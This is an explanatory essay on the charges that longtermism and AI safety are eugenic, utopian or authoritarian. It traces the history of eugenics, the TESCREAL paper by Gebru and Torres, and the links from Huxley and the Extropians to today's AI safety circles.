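# Accusations that longtermism and AI safety are eugenic, utopian or authoritarian: origins, spread and evidence

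## What are longtermism and AI safety, and what counts as eugenics?

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority today. AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Since 2021, critics have accused longtermism, and the part of AI safety tied to it, of continuing eugenics, sacrificing living people to a technological utopia, and seeking authoritarian control. The eugenics and utopia accusations come mostly from the left and from AI ethics researchers, while the accusation of authoritarianism comes mostly from technology investors and, since 2026, from the US government. The accused also belong to different camps. People use the word "eugenics" for practices as different as Nazi sterilisation and a prenatal blood test.

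### The movements

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that began around 2009 and uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. According to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, it grew through universities, philanthropy and online communities, and focused on causes such as malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. Longtermism came out of the same circle, and the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word around 2017. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) point out in *Essays on Longtermism* that most appeals to think long-term look ahead decades, or perhaps a century, while longtermists consider thousands or even millions of years.

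A stronger version of longtermism holds that the long-term future is *the* key moral priority, rather than *a* key one. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) make this precise in *The case for strong longtermism*. They consider the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend money or which career to choose, and count the "far future" as starting about 100 years from now. Their first thesis, about value, is that in those decisions every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. Their second thesis makes the corresponding claim about what people ought to do.

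The argument is mostly arithmetic. For the near future, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as a benchmark. These save a life for around $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For the far future, they use estimates of how many people may yet live: 10^14 if humanity stays on Earth about as long as a typical mammal species, 10^36 if it settles the Milky Way, and 10^45 if digital minds do so. The largest scenarios dominate the expected total even if they are very unlikely. A 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10^32 expected lives. Even using only the smallest estimate, if making a future life possible counts as much as saving a life, $100 spent on preventing extinction would match the bednets by lowering the probability of extinction by 0.025 divided by 10^14, or 2.5 in ten million billion.

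That supposition is total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. Greaves and MacAskill adopt it as a working assumption and argue that their conclusion also holds under several alternatives. They are less sure that it holds under a different treatment of very small probabilities. They also use "human" to include descendants that belong to another species or are not biological, if these have at least comparable moral status. A longtermist can instead hold the weaker view and still give most of their money to malaria charities.

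Extinction matters so much in this reasoning because it is permanent. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Standard examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI that escapes human control. Ord also lists a stable worldwide totalitarian state, since people might never escape it.

Three further groups come up constantly in this dispute:

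- The rationalist community is the network around the website LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and related blogs. Its members try to reason with less bias, and many of them worry about AI.
- Transhumanists think people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits, for instance by living much longer or becoming more intelligent.
- Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. Their best-known current, "effective accelerationism", appeared online in 2022 with a name that plays on effective altruism. They popularised "doomer" as a hostile label for someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity.

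Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. It is separate from transhumanism and accelerationism, whose supporters may hold it or find it appalling.

### Where they overlap and where they do not

People, ideas and money link the groups. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2003 he argued that total utilitarians should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space, and Greaves and MacAskill name that argument as a precedent for their own. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. He also cites *Time* magazine's finding of deep EA ties among the early staff and funders of Anthropic, another leading AI company. However, neither of the Amodei siblings who run Anthropic has identified as an effective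 altruist, which suggests that such ties are limited evidence of shared beliefs.

Many people belong to only one of these groups. Some rationalists reject effective altruism, and many effective altruists work on malaria or chicken welfare and have no interest in LessWrong. Accelerationists often share the transhumanists' hopes while opposing AI safety advocates on nearly every AI law.

AI safety is older and broader than longtermism. In 1960, more than half a century before anyone coined the word "longtermism", the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Engineers who test a medical chatbot for dangerous advice or look for failures in a driverless car are doing safety work, and they do not need a theory about the distant future to do it. A researcher who fears that AI could kill billions of people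 within her own lifetime does not need one either, because those deaths would be wrong on almost any moral view. So an accusation against longtermism does not automatically apply to AI safety, and anyone who extends it to AI safety has to show the connection.

### Eugenics, from Galton to the sterilisation laws

The English scientist Francis Galton coined "eugenics" in 1883, in a footnote that Pearson reprints in *Life of Francis Galton*. Galton wanted a short word for the science of improving stock, and his definition included race from the start, covering every influence that gives "the more suitable races or strains of blood" a better chance of prevailing over the less suitable. Two decades later, Galton's *Eugenics* (1904) defined it more blandly as the science of "all influences that improve the inborn qualities of a race".

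His followers pursued what they called positive eugenics, which meant encouraging people with desirable traits to have children, and negative eugenics, which meant discouraging or preventing everyone else from doing so. Negative eugenics became law in the United States. Positive eugenics there included "Fitter Family" contests at county fairs, where judges assessed families much as they assessed livestock, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014).

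Lombardo's *Eugenic Sterilization Laws* traces these laws back to Indiana, which passed the first one in 1907. In 1914 Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office published a model statute aimed at the "socially inadequate", a group in which he included epileptic, blind and deaf people, orphans, tramps and paupers. Virginia enacted a version in 1924 and chose a seventeen-year-old, Carrie Buck, as its first subject. Officials said that she, her mother and her baby shared a hereditary "feeblemindedness". The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". The diagnosis was false. Buck had become pregnant because a relative of her foster parents raped her, and her daughter later made the honor roll at school. The Court has never overruled the decision.

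Lombardo counts more than 60,000 people sterilised in the United States under the laws of 33 states, some as late as the mid-1970s. *Eugenics and Scientific Racism*, from the US government's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), gives nearly the same total but for 30 states. Germany's Nazi government borrowed from Laughlin's model for its own sterilisation law of 1933. Lombardo attributes more than 350,000 sterilisations to that law, and NHGRI counts at least 400,000 victims of the Nazi campaign as a whole. The regime later killed disabled adults and children, and then carried out the Holocaust. Most people associate the word "eugenics" with this history.

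### Coercive and liberal eugenics

Coercive eugenics is the use of state power or other pressure to control reproduction in order to change a population's inherited traits. Everything described in the last few paragraphs fits this definition except the county fairs, though they too were aimed at a population. Since the 1990s some philosophers have defended what they call liberal eugenics, in which parents voluntarily choose their children's genetic traits, for example by testing embryos during fertility treatment and choosing which to implant.

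According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders argue that the old programmes served the state or the race, whereas parents choose for their child or family, by their own idea of a good life. They add that the old science of heredity was hopelessly wrong. The philosopher Julian Savulescu goes further, arguing that parents who can choose among embryos have a moral obligation to pick the one with the best chance of the best life, though he opposes forcing them to.

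Critics doubt for several reasons that the two kinds can be kept separate. One is that parents who are free to choose still face the pressures of a racist or sexist society, and if enough of them make the same choice, a trait can become rare without any law against it.

A subtler objection is that the supposed obligation to choose the best child cannot be owed to any particular child. Choosing embryo A over embryo B does not make B's life better, since B is never born. The obligation must therefore be to make the world better, and the bioethicist Rebecca Bennett argues that this brings back the social aim the liberal version was meant to abandon. The philosopher Robert Sparrow adds that a government that accepted the obligation would have reason to promote it with incentives and health campaigns.

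*The Illiberality of Liberal Eugenics* (Fox, 2009) criticises liberal eugenics using liberal theory's own premises. Liberal states already compel parents to provide schooling and health care, because a child needs these to become autonomous. Fox argues that the same reasoning would let states compel safe genetic interventions that improve resistance to disease or general cognitive functioning. He presents this as a reason to doubt the liberal theory, not as a policy proposal.

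Disability advocates object that routine screening followed by abortion, or by discarding embryos, implies to people living with the condition that it would be better if they did not exist. Defenders of the practice answer that one can value a person without valuing the disability, but people who regard a disability as part of who they are may find this hard to accept.

These objections somewhat weaken the claim that embryo selection is a clean break from the old eugenics, but a couple choosing an embryo is still not equivalent to the state of Virginia forcibly sterilising people. Coercion was a large part of what made the old programmes monstrous. The critics' better arguments are about whether voluntary selection would stay voluntary and how it affects people already alive.

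The two sides also disagree about what counts as eugenics. In *Can 'eugenics' be defended?*, Veit, Anomaly and colleagues (2021) object that calling something eugenics often passes for an argument. They use the term broadly enough to cover anyone who thinks prenatal testing is justifiable, and maintain that no contemporary bioethicist wants mass sterilisation or murder. Their co-author Peter Singer is a philosopher who did much to inspire effective altruism, so the group has a stake in the dispute. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) includes condemnation in its definition, calling eugenics a "scientifically inaccurate theory" about improving humans through selective breeding. A charge of eugenics can therefore be nearly trivial or extremely grave, depending on what the accuser means. A writer who switches between these meanings can leave readers believing the grave charge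 after proving only the trivial one.

### The three charges and what each would need

The *eugenics charge* is that longtermism and related movements continue eugenics under newer names. Its best-known version appears in a paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres on "TESCREAL", their acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The *utopia charge*, which Torres also makes, is that longtermists would sacrifice people alive today for a technological paradise that may never arrive. The *authoritarian charge*, made by technology investors and more recently by US officials, is that AI safety advocates use the fear of catastrophe to gain control over AI and the people who build it.

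Each of these can rest on four different kinds of claim, and evidence for one kind often does little for another.

A claim about **descent** is that a movement's ideas or institutions come from an earlier one. After the Second World War the American Eugenics Society renamed itself the Society for the Study of Social Biology. That descent is indisputable, but it does not show what a member believed thirty years later. A claim about **what the texts say** has to be judged by the writing, read in context and with attention to whether a passage is central to the argument or an aside. A claim about **who is involved** must name people with real influence and give a reason to think that others share their views. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres, focuses on this kind of claim and objects that Torres rarely separates what people in Silicon Valley believe from the premises behind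 their debates. A claim about **consequences** concerns what happens, or would happen, when people act on the ideas, whatever they intended.

To show that longtermism descends from eugenics, someone has to trace a line from Galton's movement to today's longtermists that goes beyond a shared interest in improvement. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the TESCREAL paper reports that the "second-wave" eugenicists of the 1990s onward deny any relation to the discriminatory attitudes of the first wave, and that Gebru and Torres find the denial dubious. For longtermist texts to be eugenic, they would have to rank people by inherited worth or favour steering who has children. Total utilitarianism is not enough. Like Savulescu's obligation, it concerns how good the world is rather than what anyone owes to a particular person, but it contains no view about genes. For the charge to hold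 against the people involved, influential longtermists would have to hold eugenic views. For it to hold on consequences, there would have to be a plausible route from longtermist ideas to pressure on reproduction.

The utopia charge depends much less on ancestry. For it to hold, longtermist texts would have to justify real losses to living people for the sake of distant gains, and the consequences would have to include such losses, such as money or political attention diverted from the poor. The central comparison in Greaves and MacAskill's argument covers only far-future benefits that people can obtain "without net near-future harm", which partly answers the charge. However, money spent on the far future can't be spent on bednets, and particular people can be harmed even when there is no net harm.

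If the authoritarian charge is about policy proposals, those proposals would have to give governments or a few companies powers well beyond those that states already hold over other dangerous technologies. If it is about people, the advocates or their funders would have to end up with that power. If it is about consequences, the rules would have to concentrate power in practice, even if the people who proposed them fear concentrated power as much as Ord does.

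## Who first made the eugenics charge, and what does it say?

The eugenics charge developed mostly in the work of Torres and Gebru. Torres attacked longtermism in two magazine essays in 2021, and Gebru attacked effective altruism's influence on AI research in 2022. In April 2024, the online journal *First Monday* published their joint paper, "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loosely defined term for AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can.

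Eugenics is the paper's main subject. In the first of the 2021 essays the word does not appear at all.

### The two authors

Torres was part of the movement from 2009 to 2019 and wrote some of its literature. Their Aeon author profile lists a 2017 introduction to existential risks. They were also a visiting scholar for several months at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped set up. In the New Statesman, Torres describes longtermism's promise of abundance, indefinite lifespans and endless happiness, and explains that their upbringing had taught them to fear such promises, because people who believe they can reach a paradise of infinite value may decide that any means of reaching it is acceptable.

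The break was public. By May 2021, Torres was posting on the effective altruists' forum as philosophytorres and accusing an opponent of typically "authoritarian" behaviour for criticising a text without citing it. So Torres knows the material well and also has a grievance.

Gebru came from outside the movement and researches the harm that existing AI systems do. Her 2018 paper with the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software that classifies people's gender from photographs. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. She also co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that The Markup describes as working to increase the presence and inclusion of Black people in AI.

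Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020. She left after a dispute over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, describes a last-minute video meeting in late November at which an executive, Megan Kacholia, gave her an order that left her in tears. Google wanted her name off the paper, and she refused. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned, and TIME reports both versions. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

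### The essays of 2021 and 2022

In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres mainly attacks longtermist arithmetic. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that, with 10^14 lives still to come, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres imagines them in front of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that lowers the risk by that amount, and concludes that they would have to flip a coin to choose.

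The sum is correct if one accepts the premises, but Torres worries about what happens when powerful people accept them. Torres takes this worry partly from Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar who works on existential risk and who asked what atrocities such reasoning might excuse. Torres goes further and writes that longtermism contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe". Torres also reports that three colleagues dropped joint projects with them under pressure from longtermists, and takes this as a sign that the movement treats criticism as sacrilege.

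Torres also says in the essay that longtermism arguably supports white supremacy, a term they use in the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley's sense of a whole social system in which white people control most power and resources. Torres's evidence is a passage from the 2013 dissertation of Nick Beckstead, a longtermist philosopher. Beckstead suggests that saving a life in a rich country may matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more. Many readers find this repellent, but the passage is not eugenic in any ordinary sense, because Beckstead's reasons are economic and he makes no claim about genes or about who should have children.

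Torres's list of what longtermists mean by humanity's "potential" does point towards the later eugenics charge. It includes replacing humanity with a superior "posthuman" species. The wording is Torres's own, and whether longtermists want this became one of the main points in dispute.

Torres's second essay, "Against longtermism", came out in *Aeon* that October and made the case at greater length. Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research centre that Bostrom ran, replied on the effective altruists' forum. One of them, in *Remarks about longtermism*, disputed Torres's claim that it is "difficult to overstate" the philosophy's influence, arguing that it would be easy to do so, for example by claiming that most people have heard of longtermism and changed their lives because of it. The writer also objected that Torres treats longtermism and techno-utopianism as one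 thing, although someone can care about the far future without wanting posthumans or space colonies.

Another FHI researcher, Avital Balwit, wrote a fuller rebuttal. Torres responded in *A harmful idea* by reproducing her whole text with corrections inserted, arguing that she had got almost everything wrong.

One valid objection to the essays is that they quote Bostrom out of context. Torres quotes Bostrom as writing that priorities one to four should be to reduce existential risk, but leaves out the sentence's opening words, "For standard utilitarians". The omission makes a remark about what one moral theory implies read as a statement of Bostrom's own beliefs.

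*Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022) appeared in *Wired* at the end of November 2022, a few weeks after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange had put effective altruism under scrutiny. Gebru describes the movement as overwhelmingly white and male, with alarming influence. Her central claim is that it now drives the AI research agenda and has set off a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. Many people in AI safety make a version of this complaint, particularly about OpenAI and Anthropic.

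Gebru also offers an alternative that anticipates the 2024 paper's recommendation. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built language technology to help revive te reo Māori, the Māori language. She explains that the broadcaster wrote a data licence based on the Māori principle of guardianship, so that Māori people benefit first from any data taken from them. She contrasts this with Stability AI, a company that scraped artists' work without their consent while promising AI for the people.

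### The word "eugenics" arrives in 2023

The eugenics charge became central in early 2023, when Torres curated a series for the news site Truthdig called "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century: New Names, Old Ideas". Torres and Gebru coined "TESCREAL" while Torres was working on the series, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a public conversation between them. Gebru had come to the project through an interest in eugenics.

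The same year, she gave a talk at an academic conference on trustworthy machine learning under almost the same title as the later paper. Researchers began citing the talk before the paper came out. *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* (2023), for example, cited it seven months before the paper appeared.

A much larger audience met this line of criticism in March 2023, though this version hardly mentioned eugenics. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in support. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, accused the letter's organisers of fearmongering and hype, and called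 longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the actual harms of AI systems.

They named three such harms: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, synthetic media is flooding the world, and power is concentrating in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking synthetic media. But they thought the urgent need was regulation to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products do. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

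The statement also calls "powerful digital minds" imaginary, a claim that was easier to defend in early 2023 than now. Its complaints about labour, data and concentrated power do not depend on that claim.

Gebru and colleagues mention eugenics only in a footnote. The letter had listed it, alongside human cloning, as an example of a technology with "potentially catastrophic" effects. They object to the word "potentially", since eugenics has harmed people from the 19th century until today. The complaint about wording is fair, but the Future of Life Institute gave the list as examples of dangerous technologies that society has managed to halt, so the footnote is poor evidence that the letter's organisers approve of eugenics.

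### The argument of the TESCREAL paper

Gebru and Torres begin their 2024 paper by asking why so many people are trying to build AGI. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, their evidence comes from the writings of leading figures in the AGI movement, investigative reporting on who funds whom, and historians' work on eugenics and transhumanism. Their argument has five steps.

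1. The seven TESCREAL movements descend from Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Galton, lasted into the 1970s, and worked slowly, by influencing who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of altering people within a single generation. Transhumanism is the bridge between them, because eugenicists developed it. The key figure is the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. Globaia, a group that publishes a digest of the paper, dates the modern transhumanist movement only to the late 1980s, so the line from Huxley to today's technologists has about thirty years to cross.

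2. The movements share people, organisations and money. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk each belong to several parts of the bundle, on the authors' account. They name other wealthy backers, among them Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and Marc Andreessen, and credit current and former billionaires with putting tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. The list is an odd one. Andreessen campaigns against AI safety rules, and Moskovitz and Tallinn have paid for a good deal of the AI safety field.

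3. The movements share a goal, and that is how Gebru and Torres account for the odd list. They compare the bundle to a religion with both a heaven and an apocalypse. If developers give AGI the right values, it solves humanity's problems and opens the way to a posthuman paradise. If they fail, the "default outcome" is "doom". Many of the people who warn about doom still think the prize is worth pursuing. Someone like Andreessen and someone like Tallinn can therefore fight over the danger while wanting the same destination.

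4. The old eugenicists' attitudes have survived in these circles. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, Gebru and Torres list racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism. As evidence they quote offensive remarks by prominent members, and cite support for the work of Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and intelligence. They also point to a preoccupation with IQ, which they trace to the first eugenicists. A set of notes on one of Gebru's lectures, doabell, in *Talk by Dr. Gebru*, records a further example: a scheme within effective altruism for scoring people by their "potential expected long-term instrumental value", which she presented as a use of IQ.

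5. The attempt to build AGI is already hurting people. A system that its makers intend for any task at all has no defined scope, and engineers cannot design proper tests for it. It also needs enormous amounts of energy and datasets too large for anyone to document. Gebru and Torres argue that poor and marginalised groups bear most of the cost, both from the environmental damage and from biased or unsafe outputs. Meanwhile companies avoid blame by talking about their products as if they were humanlike agents, as though nobody had built them.

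Gebru and Torres conclude that the AGI race is a means of advancing eugenic ideals and is not a scientific or engineering project.

The claim of descent needs to be tested separately, because it is easier to assert intellectual ancestry than to judge how much it matters. The evidence on attitudes is real but limited. Quotations from well-known people show that some of them hold ugly views, and their prominence matters. However, Gebru and Torres say that the attitudes are "pervasive" in the community, and a collection of quotations cannot show how common they are.

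The step about present harm is the strongest, and it barely depends on the other four. It supports the paper's recommendation, whereas the history supports only the title. Someone who has never heard of Galton can agree that nobody knows how to test a machine meant for everything. Even if every AGI researcher admired Galton, it would still be an open question whether their product was safe.

### The recommendation: systems with a defined scope

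Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop trying to build what they call an "everything system" and instead build "well-defined, well-scoped systems that prioritize people's safety". The idea comes from ordinary engineering, where a designer states what the product is for, who will use it and under what conditions, and then tests it under those conditions. For example, the makers of speech recognition software for te reo Māori can collect recordings of old and young speakers from different regions, count the errors for each group, and decide whether the results are good enough.

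A general chatbot has no such specification. The same product may draft a contract and discuss a teenager's medication. Definitions of AGI do not help much either. OpenAI's charter, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes it, refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is a prediction about the labour market, and nobody could write a test plan from it.

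There are two reasonable objections to this. First, developers and outside evaluators can test a general model for particular dangers, such as helping with a cyberattack, without listing every use it might have. But passing many such tests is little evidence that a model is free of dangers nobody thought to test for, and AI safety researchers worry about this at least as much as Gebru does. Second, people value general systems largely because they keep finding uses that no designer planned, so a rule that allowed only scoped systems would give up much of that value.

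*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reaches a similar recommendation without relying on the eugenics charge. It argues that the field should drop AGI as its guiding aim, partly because researchers cannot agree on what AGI is or what risks it carries. It cites Gebru and Torres as one of several works that dispute the motives and scientific standing of claims about AGI.

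### How AI safety comes into it

Gebru and Torres place people who fear AGI in the same project as people who want to build it. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that people who dreamed of a civilisation of trillions among the stars decided that superintelligent AI was the most direct way to get there. Torres says this dream is a central reason why OpenAI and Google DeepMind exist to pursue AGI. As AGI came closer, some of the dreamers began to fear that it would kill everyone and prevent the utopia, so on this view AI safety began as quality control for the AGI project.

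In the paper, Gebru and Torres also accuse AGI developers of using talk of existential risk to present themselves as "AI safety" organisations protecting humanity's future, while they release unsafe products, gather power and avoid answering for harm they have already done.

This describes OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well. Both began with promises about safety and then raced to build more capable models. They usually answer that AGI is coming anyway and that it is better for cautious developers to be at the front. The companies have an interest in believing this argument, but it could still be right.

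The description fits people who want AGI development to stop less well. Yudkowsky, Torres's example of a doom-monger, thinks that building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions would kill everyone on Earth. He still hopes for a transhumanist future eventually, so Torres can fairly say that he only wants to postpone the utopia. Even so, it is hard to blame him for an AGI race that he campaigns to halt.

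The TESCREAL label fits worst for people who came to AI safety with no interest in posthumans. In May 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wrote about the danger of "rogue AI". People of Color in Tech (2023) reports that Gebru responded on Twitter that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle" and was "prominently citing people like Nick Bostrom". Citing Bostrom on how a machine might escape control does not commit anyone to his views on human enhancement, just as using Galton's statistics does not make someone a eugenicist. If citing him is enough to belong to the bundle, the label covers nearly everyone who has written seriously about the subject.

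Later writers have widened the claim. In their abstract, Gebru and Torres attribute eugenic roots to the framework that motivates the goal of building AGI. Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, restate the thesis as one about the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement itself. They acknowledge temporary calls to stop AGI development, but hold that fear of an apocalypse mostly spurs members of the bundle to build AGI first. They also draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that the West's idea of "Man" passes for all of humanity while leaving Black people out. In their view, the humanity that AI safety sets out to save leaves Black people out too, and anti-Blackness is a catastrophe already under way. This raises a serious question about whose lives people in the field have in mind, whether or not AI safety descends from eugenics.

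### The paper's own qualifications

Gebru and Torres are more careful in the paper than Gebru was on Twitter, and they do not accuse everyone who works on AI of eugenics. They write that the seven ideologies are what propels the race, but that some of the people taking part in it do not share them. They also accept that people working on AGI may not notice how close they are to these communities. Globaia's digest adds that not everyone in the seven movements believes everything the paper describes.

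The qualifications also make the thesis harder to check. If the ideology can drive the race through people who do not hold it and have never noticed it, then their sincere denials are not evidence against the thesis. In a reply in Asterisk, Ozy Brennan describes the bundle as a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the name is informative.

A better test would compare the ideology with other explanations of the AI race, and Gebru had already supplied one. In their statement of March 2023, Gebru and colleagues wrote that the race towards ever larger AI experiments is "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". Once chatbots began to sell, a company seeking only profit would have had good reason to pursue general-purpose AI, even without believing in a posthuman civilisation. Both explanations could be partly right. Believers could have founded the first laboratories and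 profit could have become the main motive later, which is probably close to what happened at OpenAI. But the more of the race profit explains, the less remains for any ideology, eugenic or not, to explain.

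## Do these movements descend from eugenics, and would that discredit them?

Gebru and Torres trace two lines from the eugenics movement to today's AI laboratories, one through transhumanism, the Extropians and the rationalists, and the other through the idea of general intelligence. Some of these links are beyond dispute, and a few are closer than the movements' defenders tend to admit. But there is little evidence that the later movements took views about heredity from eugenics along with people and vocabulary.

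### Julian Huxley and the thirty-year gap

Huxley was active in the eugenics movement both before and after he developed his idea of transhumanism. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) lists his posts in the Eugenics Society: Fellow from 1925, member of its Council from 1931, Vice-President from 1937 to 1944, and President from 1959 to 1962. He sketched out transhumanism in February 1951 as a new religion for the future, lectured on it that year and published his essay on it in 1957. In 1962, according to a page from the University of Fribourg, he told a symposium that civilisation was "becoming dysgenic", meaning that its genetic quality was falling, and called for new techniques of human reproduction.

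Eugenics was also part of Huxley's own transhumanism. He thought that humanity had to take charge of its own evolution, and Dunér finds that throughout his life Huxley favoured discouraging people he thought genetically "inferior" from having children. But he opposed Nazi racial theory, and in 1935 he co-wrote *We Europeans*, a well-known attack on it.

It is much less clear whether today's transhumanists got their ideas from him. Max More and Natasha Vita-More, who helped build the modern movement, both play down his role, though they have an obvious reason to distance it from him. More credits him with an early use of the word but says he never developed a philosophical position, and Vita-More calls the connection a "misconception". Their anthology of more than forty transhumanist essays does not include his. The historian Elise Bohan also calls the link an "error", but Dunér points out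 that she relies on More and Vita-More for this.

Dunér's own research fills much of the gap between Huxley and the late 1980s. The psychologist Abraham Maslow wrote in a 1967 letter that he had found Huxley's word "trans-humanistic" useful. The physicist Gerald Feinberg drew on Huxley in *The Prometheus Project* (1969), where he urged humanity to choose its long-term goals together. A less direct link runs through Huxley's brother Aldous to Timothy Leary, the advocate of psychedelic drugs. Max More later put Leary's *Info-Psychology* on a list of books that expressed Extropian ideas. The idea that people could direct their own evolution clearly survived, but it is harder to see that the old eugenics did, since one of Leary's slogans was "Escape the gene pools".

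Dunér allows that the wider trends might have taken the same course without Huxley, and she does not claim that he caused the modern movement. She thinks the main change was a shift in focus from the species to the individual. Huxley wanted the whole species to change and did not think everyone should be free to choose as they pleased, whereas later transhumanists mostly wanted to enhance themselves. Nazi eugenics had discredited state control. The historian Alison Bashford, whose work Dunér builds on, sees the place of the individual as the only real difference between Huxley and the later transhumanists.

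That may be the only difference, but it is a very large one, roughly that between coercive and liberal eugenics. The ideas descended from Huxley's therefore amount at most to liberal eugenics. Dunér prefers the term "eugenic impulse" for a wish to relieve suffering and perfect human beings, which she also finds in ordinary modern medicine. If transhumanists inherited this impulse, they share it with anyone who has had a prenatal test.

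### From the Extropians to LessWrong

The Extropians were a small, mostly libertarian group of technological optimists. More and a fellow philosophy student, who wrote as Tom Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and an email list followed in 1991. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), members earnestly discussed AI, mind uploading and civilisation on many planets. An early version of their principles included "spontaneous order", the economist Friedrich Hayek's term for order that arises without anyone directing it. People who believed in this principle were unlikely to want a government board deciding who could have children.

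The link between this group and the rationalists is among the best documented, because some of the same people were in both. Yudkowsky posted on the Extropian list in the 1990s. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, which at first planned to build a superintelligent AI and later worked to prevent one from causing a catastrophe. He then blogged with the economist Robin Hanson, another regular on the list, before starting LessWrong. Bostrom was also on the list, and in 1996 sent it a racist email about intelligence. His 2002 paper introducing the term "existential risk" appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, previously called the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

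One important strand of AI safety therefore does come from the Extropians. Critics infer that eugenic attitudes came with it. Bostrom's email is evidence about him and about what someone could post on the Extropians' mailing list, but being on the list is weak evidence of anyone else's views on heredity. Several pioneers of digital currency were also members, including Hal Finney, who received the first bitcoin payment. Cryptocurrency descends from the Extropians about as much as LessWrong does, and few people would call it eugenic for that reason.

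Cosmism is the weakest item in the bundle. Modern cosmism is mainly associated with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who envisages humans merging with technology. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist.

### The separate origins of effective altruism

Effective altruism began independently of Huxley and the Extropians. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), Peter Singer argued that you ought to save a child from drowning in a pond if you can, even if it muddies your clothes. He also argued that distance makes no moral difference, so someone who can prevent a death from famine abroad with little sacrifice has the same duty. In 2007 two hedge fund employees founded GiveWell to find the charities with the best evidence behind them. Two years later, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate a tenth of their income.

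Rationalists joined effective altruism early and in large numbers, and many brought their concern about AI with them. Religion News Service describes effective altruism as arising "in tandem" with rationalism, which fits the record better than the claim that it descended from rationalism.

Longtermism has more mixed origins. It draws partly on Bostrom's work on existential risk, which has a transhumanist background, and partly on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who was not a transhumanist. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everybody would also prevent all future human history. Parfit's reasoning alone supports most of the longtermist argument.

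Torres has conceded part of this point, writing in an FAQ that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare do not count as TESCREALists. This is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that effective altruism itself grew out of eugenics, since the movement started with poverty and animal welfare.

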